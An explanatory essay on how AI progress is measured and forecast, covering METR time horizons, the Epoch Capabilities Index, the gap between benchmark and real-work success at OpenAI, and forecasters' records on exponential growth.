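To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and the rest were estimates.

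METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally and wrote that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

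Harder tasks solve the problem, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, more than all the attempts in the original study combined. That could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will catch up in less than four months with a suite that reaches twice the best model's current horizon. Longer tasks also take longer to time people on, so the measurement tends to fall behind just when progress is fastest.

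A saturated task suite can make progress look slower or faster than it is. Scores that level off near 100% look like a slowdown in AI even if the models are still improving. Time horizons have no such ceiling, because the fitted curve can reach 50% success at a length beyond the longest task in the suite. The estimate then depends on the curve's assumed shape and on a few remaining failures, so one faulty task can move it by hours.

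### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, combines the results of many existing benchmarks, including saturated ones, so it doesn't require a new set of tasks. It works even though no model has been tested on all of them.

The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The formula for a model's expected score is

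score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as METR's, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of human time. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

An invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how the scale links results from different tests. On the easier benchmark, an old model scores 27% and a newer model 88%. By the formula, the old model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the newer one is two units above it, so they are three units apart. On the harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model 88%, which is another three units. The latest model is therefore six units above the old one, although the two never took the same test. On the easier benchmark, the latest model would have scored about 99%, so its three-unit lead over the newer model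 would have looked like a gain of 11 percentage points.

ECI units have no meaning outside the index. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. A score of 150 is also not "50% better" than a score of 100. ECI scores compare models using more evidence than any single benchmark provides, but they lack the plain meaning of a time horizon, which is measured in hours.

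### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. For the indexes, a steady pace means gaining the same number of points each year. The analysis used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady pace there means a constant doubling time, and a speed-up means growth faster than exponential.

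A curve with more bends always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit proves little. The researchers instead tested the predictions of eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early data only and measured how far it missed the results of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test.

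On three of the four measures, the straight line predicted clearly worse than the best alternative, which used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but can't determine the exact rate. Preparing the data in other ways, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress, didn't change the conclusion.

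The exception was WeirdML V2, where one straight line predicted best. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their trial-and-error training on such conditions. The analysis may also have missed a change in pace because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may be slower where answers are hard to check, since the three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics. WeirdML V2's steady pace can't show this, because it is also a programming benchmark scored by a computer.

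Later evidence supports the same conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on AECI, an index of benchmark results, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case in full.

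### The problem of unequal units

Any statement about the speed of AI progress assumes that every step on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. The essay *General capability* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A thermometer has it, because one degree is always the same amount of warmth, but an exam does not. If one pupil gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics exam and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

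Of the two best-known charts of AI progress, the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, suggesting steady improvement, while time horizons, plotted in hours, curve sharply upwards, suggesting an explosion. Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5, at a little over five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be larger than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. If doublings measured it, the same step would be fairly ordinary. The data can't be used to choose between these readings, because they contain only successes and failures on tasks.

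The ECI's units come from its formula, an S-shaped curve that makes the distance from 27% to 50% one unit and from 50% to 88% two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the overall picture would hardly change.

Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Suppose AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability. Models would still climb from low scores to high ones on every new test, and progress could look as steady as before. The ECI's slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if all benchmark curves have exactly the same shape, apart from their position and steepness, and real benchmarks fit that assumption only approximately. He adds that the 2024 speed-up could appear in both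 the ECI and the time horizon because they share a measurement flaw, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch supports the general objection, because it is a measured case of equal steps on METR's chart being unequal steps in difficulty. Their remedy, a better conversion from time to difficulty, doesn't fully resolve Lewis's objection, since it still relies on an S-shaped curve to define difficulty. His argument therefore rules out claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year", and "AI ability is accelerating" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale. His argument doesn't affect the narrower claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling faster than before, because hours of human work are equal units.

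The ranking of models also remains valid, at least roughly. A model that scores higher on a sound test is probably better at what the test measures, whatever the size of the gap. Part of Epoch AI's finding, that reasoning models outscored other models of the same date, depends only on this ranking. The ranking can differ between skills, as it did for Astra and Fable 5.1.

Predictions that AI will do a particular task by a particular date don't require a scale. Someone who predicted in July 2025 that AI would solve every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem before the end of 2026 would have been right whichever scale was used to measure capability. Ruth could predict whether a model available in December 2027 will be able to match a month of a client's receipts to the bank statement without a mistake in at least nineteen of twenty attempts, and she could check the answer in an afternoon.

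## How far test results carry over to real work

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Many people still read a time horizon of 27 hours as a statement about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople who repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

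### How test tasks differ from jobs

A METR task comes with clear instructions and needs no knowledge of earlier conversations. Ruth's work is rarely like that. When a client's bank balance is $40 lower than the books, the explanation may be something the client mentioned on the phone last March, which Ruth knows but a freelancer would have to find out. For METR's timings, Kwa and colleagues used specialists who, like the freelancer, knew the field but had no background in the particular task. The recorded times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. If a task that METR counts as two hours would take an insider thirty minutes, an agent that completes it saves the insider only thirty minutes.

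Automatic scoring checks whether a program passes its tests, but a colleague would also check whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, would not be accepted into the real project.

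Test tasks can also differ from real work in how much developers train models on them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that developers are actively trying to improve their models on the kind of tasks METR uses. Tasks that a computer can score are convenient both for testing models and for training them by trial and error, so scores on them can rise faster than performance on other work, even without cheating. METR fits its curves without using release dates, so the post goes too far when it also argues that METR's method produces a steady exponential trend almost automatically. But the trend could still be real for these tasks and faster than progress on others.

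### What happened to tasks from real researchers

OpenAI has published some of the best data on this question, because its researchers now hand much of their daily work to agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The sequel, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), looked more closely at where agents succeed and fail.

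EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). The second kind of work is programming, the field in which AI has improved most. Agents may have done worse at it because serving code has to fit a large existing system and work under heavy use, which a quick test can't fully reproduce.

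These rates count only unaided successes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents "fail" 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but some of those failures may be tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention by a researcher. Agents with some supervision therefore succeeded more than twice as often on those tasks as agents without it.

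For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system classify tasks as successes or failures, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If clear outcomes are more common in easy work, the success rates are too high for research as a whole. The task lengths are also estimates, not timings. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. They may have learned to choose suitable tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement, or become more ambitious, which would hide some of it.

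When asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. But people still decided what was worth trying, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026.

### Naam's calculation

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares what agents do inside OpenAI and Google with what the benchmark trend predicts. He thinks such data refute the forecasts based on METR's chart.

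Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real use with the METR horizon predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). His ratios imply that the real-use length is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The predicted horizon is a little over six hours, which is 33 times the real-use length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. For the best models available on September 1, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's real-use length and 177 times Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

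We can do a rough check using OpenAI's published success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. We take 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of these tasks and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
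| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his starting point is sound. But the 16-minute estimate is imprecise, because it is far shorter than any task in the two groups. A success rate of 32% instead of 35% on the longer tasks would have implied a horizon of 28 minutes.

The table also qualifies his claim about growth. Over seven months, the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. At 50% success, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, whereas METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a 3.8-fold increase. By the 50% measure, OpenAI's agents were improving at real tasks nearly as fast as the benchmark trend, but they were barely becoming more dependable on short ones.

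### Replies to Naam

The first of Naam's three objections to his own argument is that the ECI may be the wrong index. Time horizons grow exponentially as ECI scores rise, so an error of a few points in a model's score can multiply its predicted horizon. METR measures horizons directly, without converting from ECI scores. At the usual ratio of about five to one, its 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80% success. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's ratio of 33. But his figure of 26.7 hours, taken as an 80% horizon, is about five times as long as METR's results suggest. The objection therefore refutes the ratios of 133 and 177, but the smaller ones roughly hold.

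A second objection is that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Its progress has recently sped up, which is some reason to suspect a lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace is 1.3 to 3 times what it was, a range outsiders can't narrow because of Anthropic's redactions. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current pace. In September, Anthropic's best public model was two points behind OpenAI's on the ECI. Anthropic may well have stronger models in private use, but a lead of 18 months would be very surprising.

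The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible for anyone, is the most serious. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for daily work. An 80% success standard permits failure on only 20% of tasks, so even a small share of impossible tasks uses up most of the permitted failures. No agent can achieve 80% overall if more than 20% are impossible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks had been impossible, the October figures would imply an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the rest, or about 77 minutes if 30% had been.

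OpenAI has not published what share of the tasks are impossible, or how often its own researchers succeed at the tasks. Only about half of the human attempts succeeded in METR's largest group of original tasks, so people might often miss an 80% standard too. But even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the real horizon would be only about a quarter of the five and a half hours that METR's measurements imply.

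Part of the remaining gap may come from how task length is measured. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the project, and METR's to people who don't, an hour covers more work in OpenAI's data. At 50% success, the gap between METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's two hours and 13 minutes is twelvefold. If insiders worked four times as fast as outsiders, as in the thirty-minute example above, adjusting for this would reduce the gap to threefold. Errors in METR's timings would probably matter less, since the systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested changes horizons by a factor of 2.3.

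Naam is right that METR's horizon should not be read as the length of assignment a company can hand over without supervision. The agents of October 2026 did about as well on OpenAI's real tasks as GPT-5 had done on METR's tests in August 2025, a lag of a little over a year. But his title is stronger than this evidence supports. The charts measure performance on well-specified tasks, and METR presents them that way, so the mistake is applying them directly to other work. His evidence also doesn't settle how fast performance on that work is catching up, because the answer differs between 50% and 80% success.

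### Tests of judgment

OpenAI's figures cover only tasks with a recognizable outcome. In November 2026, METR also tested models on AI research work in which quality is a matter of judgment. In one task, the models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

On the first task, Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR's verdict that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Readers need both, because the first leaves out a year of improvement and the second alone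 might lead them to expect a model to replace the people who design METR's tests.

Work that is hard to check still differs greatly from work that is easy to check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends there to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, and two experts may disagree about whether an evaluation is any good.

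*three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, describes what researchers do without such a measure. They can build special tests, which often depend on imperfect AI judges, or rely on their daily experience with the models. The author imagines that most rely on experience, and finds that a model's research ideas often need major changes. So for this kind of work, even specialists are in something like Ruth's position and have to generalize from the answers they happen to have seen.

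### From more code to more software

An agent can complete a task perfectly without improving the outcome the task was meant to improve, as software teams have already found.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says many companies and teams have reached the point where AI can write nearly all their code. They ship software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He recalls that many people had hoped or feared that software output would increase enormously at this point and engineers would become obsolete. He adds that people are still learning about the drawbacks, which include poorer code, trouble maintaining it and burnout.

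A calculation with invented numbers shows why a large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the total effort per release falls to

0.6 + 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.73

of what it was, so the team can produce 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4 times, as many releases. Engineers know the limit behind this as Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time at all, this team could release only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much software as before. To go further, it would have to speed up the other work as well.

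Narayanan expects this pattern to hold generally. He distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating every task from automating the whole process. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. He also observes that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He argues that AI makes this worse because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. But he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

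Anthropic's recent progress looks like a counterexample, since AI seems to have sped up the development of better models as well as the writing of code. Mowshowitz stresses METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But the evidence for the faster pace comes from benchmark scores, so it mainly shows progress on the kind of work that benchmarks cover. A company that trains models also finds out whether a change has helped much sooner than most firms, which have to wait for customers to respond.

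Results at one stage can also change quickly. In a METR trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, but by February 2026 METR had concluded that newer models were speeding developers up. The moderate gain in shipping speed could grow too, because teams that have only recently started producing more code may not yet have reorganized how they review and release it.

### Which work keeps pace

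The benchmark trend is the best guide to work that someone can describe completely and check easily, such as formal proofs, self-contained programs and making existing code run faster. These two conditions matter more than the field, as the low success rate on serving code shows. Matching a month of Ruth's receipts to a bank statement meets both conditions, because the model has both records and the totals have to agree. She can use the trend to forecast when AI will do this reliably, provided that she looks at success rates well above 50%.

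Agents' performance on assignments inside an existing organization lags behind their test results. OpenAI's data suggest that the lag for unaided agents is a little over a year at 50% success and longer at 80%. Ruth could shorten it by writing down what she knows about each client, since some of an agent's failures come from missing information rather than lack of ability. She might still have to answer a question or two per client, but an agent that needs only that much help is useful enough for many purposes.

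AI lags further on work that depends on judgment, and no one can yet say by how many months. There is no answer key for deciding whether a client's business can afford a second shop, and the outcome may take years to appear. Models may be getting better at such advice, as they did at designing evaluations, but Ruth can't work out how fast from a time horizon measured on software.

Results that depend on many people change most slowly. Even if an agent could prepare all of Ruth's accounts overnight, she would still have to wait for clients to send their receipts.

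## How well people predict fast growth, in general and in AI

A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has recently, grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three. Most people who see the early part of such a series expect far less. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. The bias only partly fits forecasters' record on AI, though it is an obvious explanation for why AI keeps surprising people. Forecasters have also expected too much of some technologies.

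### Guessing how a series continues

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, probably the first experiment on the subject. They gave people the start of a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition. Each of these numbers is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps later is 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

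Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), sum up these answers in a formula. If the real series multiplies by *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

α × *e*^(β*b*)

β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α measures a general willingness to name large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above *b* is 1, so if a person has a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, their guesses grow by a factor of 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72. The table compares that person's guesses with the correct values and with a straight line that adds the last increase, 93, at each step.

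| Step | Correct value | Straight line | Guess with β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (given) | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 6 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 334 | 221 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 520 | 330 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 613 | 403 |

The usual description of the bias is that people draw a straight line where the data curve upwards. On this model they do multiply, but by far too little, and can end up below the straight line. (With α at 1.1, the last guess would be about 650, just above it.)

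*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points from the same range. The researchers asked 128 psychology students to continue series of three, five or seven numbers, such as 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The curves fitted to their answers imply typical guesses of about 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven, where the correct continuation is about 8,100. The researchers' explanation is that people look at the first few differences, which are smaller when the points are closer together. Students who saw fewer numbers expected a larger answer, but had no better sense of the growth rate. If this carries over to AI, a person who tries every new model may expect less progress in the next year than someone who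 has tried only two.

Students did much better with shrinking series. A series that falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 will reach 3 five steps later, so most of the fall has already happened. On such series, the best quarter of Timmers and Wagenaar's students predicted correctly, and the median student took more than half of the rate into account.

People also find doubling times easier than percentages. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a study of epidemics, one group learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Either way, about a thousand cases become about a million in thirty days. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Both groups did worse at estimating how many cases a slower spread would prevent. The right answer was again close to a million, and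 the medians were 8,600 and 82,000.

METR reports its trend as a doubling time, which is the easier form. But the doubling time has shortened from seven months to 3.6, and people in the epidemic study were worst at judging changes of rate. Over three years, the old rate multiplies a time horizon by about 35 and the new one by about 1,000.

### Loans and the coronavirus

Growth bias also appears where people have money at stake. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used US household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase paid off in twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might well say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and on average owes little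 more than half of it.

Stango and Zinman argue that one bias makes people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of savings. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. They also benefited more from financial advice. Ruth, as a bookkeeper, would calculate compound interest rather than guess it.

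In March 2020, people misjudged the recent exponential growth in coronavirus cases, even though the figures were public and in the news every day. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

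### The same charge against AI commentators

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, that commentators were misjudging AI's progress the way people had misjudged the spread of Covid-19. In early 2020, he wrote, politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it predictable. Commentators on AI, he thought, saw it make programming mistakes and concluded that it would never reach human level, although a few years earlier it could hardly program at all. Or they noticed little difference between two successive models in conversation and decided that progress had stopped.

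Schrittwieser instead continued METR's trend and predicted that models could work on their own for eight hours by the middle of 2026. On METR's scale, they reached that level early, as Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. Months later, though, agents inside OpenAI were still far from eight hours on real assignments.

Schrittwieser's comparison with an epidemic has a weak point, because nobody has an equally good explanation for why time horizons should keep doubling. An epidemic grows exponentially because every infected person can infect others, and it slows when the virus runs out of people to infect. Schrittwieser also works for a company that benefits when people expect a lot from AI, although that doesn't affect whether his prediction came true.

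His diagnosis may not fit everyone he criticizes, either. A person has to have seen some growth to misjudge its rate. Ruth had tried one chatbot on one day in August 2024 and assumed that what she saw wouldn't change. The bias is a better explanation for people who have seen METR's chart and still expect next year's models to be only slightly better than this year's.

### The tournament of 2022

Numerical forecasts give us firmer evidence than commentary does. In 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172,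 that had been resolved by mid-2025.

The table gives the probability each group assigned to each result before AI achieved it. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU covers a wide range of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last result, which AI systems reached in July 2025, is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

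| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One result that had been given a 2.3% chance would prove little. The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. The surprise was clearly worse for the superforecasters. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 500 by the experts' figures and one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

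Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt began organizing forecasts of AI benchmarks. Professionals forecasting through the company Hypermind predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but it was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that these professionals underestimated progress by the widest margins. Steinhardt and the users of the forecasting website Metaculus were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the outcomes more closely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

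The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

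The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. They may therefore have done better on AI less because they knew the field than because people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### A simple rule that is hard to beat

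The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules. One is to predict no change, and the other, trend extrapolation, is to predict a continuation of the past rate of change. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

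*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, solar energy and genomics has been remarkably regular, and forecasters can use that regularity.

The participants forecast much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, so its overall success is no reason to expect little change in AI.

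### A survey for 2025

Forecasters who concentrated on AI and looked only a year ahead did better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. The group was unusual in that most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI has published the results, including the starting values the organizers supplied.

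| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (work on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
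| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. (On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert.) OSWorld is one of the two that were too low, although Epoch AI counts it as fairly close. Epoch AI wrote that when the best known score was 66.3%. The corrected score is 72.6%, which puts the median forecast nearly 13 points too low.

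The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, a reminder that trends on a benchmark have to stop. Some forecasters reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and predicted a score near the top. But the leading models' scores began rising more slowly at around 80%. On RE-Bench, a few people even predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, whereas exponential growth bias would have made their predictions too low.

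Forecasters missed by the most on revenue, which was annualized, meaning what a company would take in over a year at its current rate. The starting value they were given, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from the correct value would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains a good part of the error. The rest came from growth that nobody would have found in the past data. Many forecasters wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

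Forecasts of other effects had mixed results. The group gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did. One event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but the written reasons for it contained an error. Many people argued that a model could hardly invent a truly new kind of threat, which still seems right. But they also didn't expect models to give beginners meaningful help, which was enough for the higher rating and which GPT-5.2 seems able to give. Public concern about technology stayed far below the forecast. Epoch AI's author suspects that technologists overrate the importance of their own subject, as economists often complain.

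These results don't show how well any one person would have done. Taking the median of hundreds of people's answers cancels out many individual errors, as it did in the 2022 tournament. People who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey also knew the recent trends better than most people did.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In one early miss, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

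The forecast was too low, but the apparent error of five years depends on only a few problems. A reader pointed out below the article that the result rests on fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before.

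A forecast of METR's time horizon made in the spring of 2026 is more revealing, because we can compare it with several trends. In a survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

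The experts' figure corresponds to one doubling every 216 days, or about seven months, which is close to the trend METR had first published a year earlier. By January 2026, METR had also published faster trends for more recent models. Extending those from 1.5 hours to the end of December gives very different results.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
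| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

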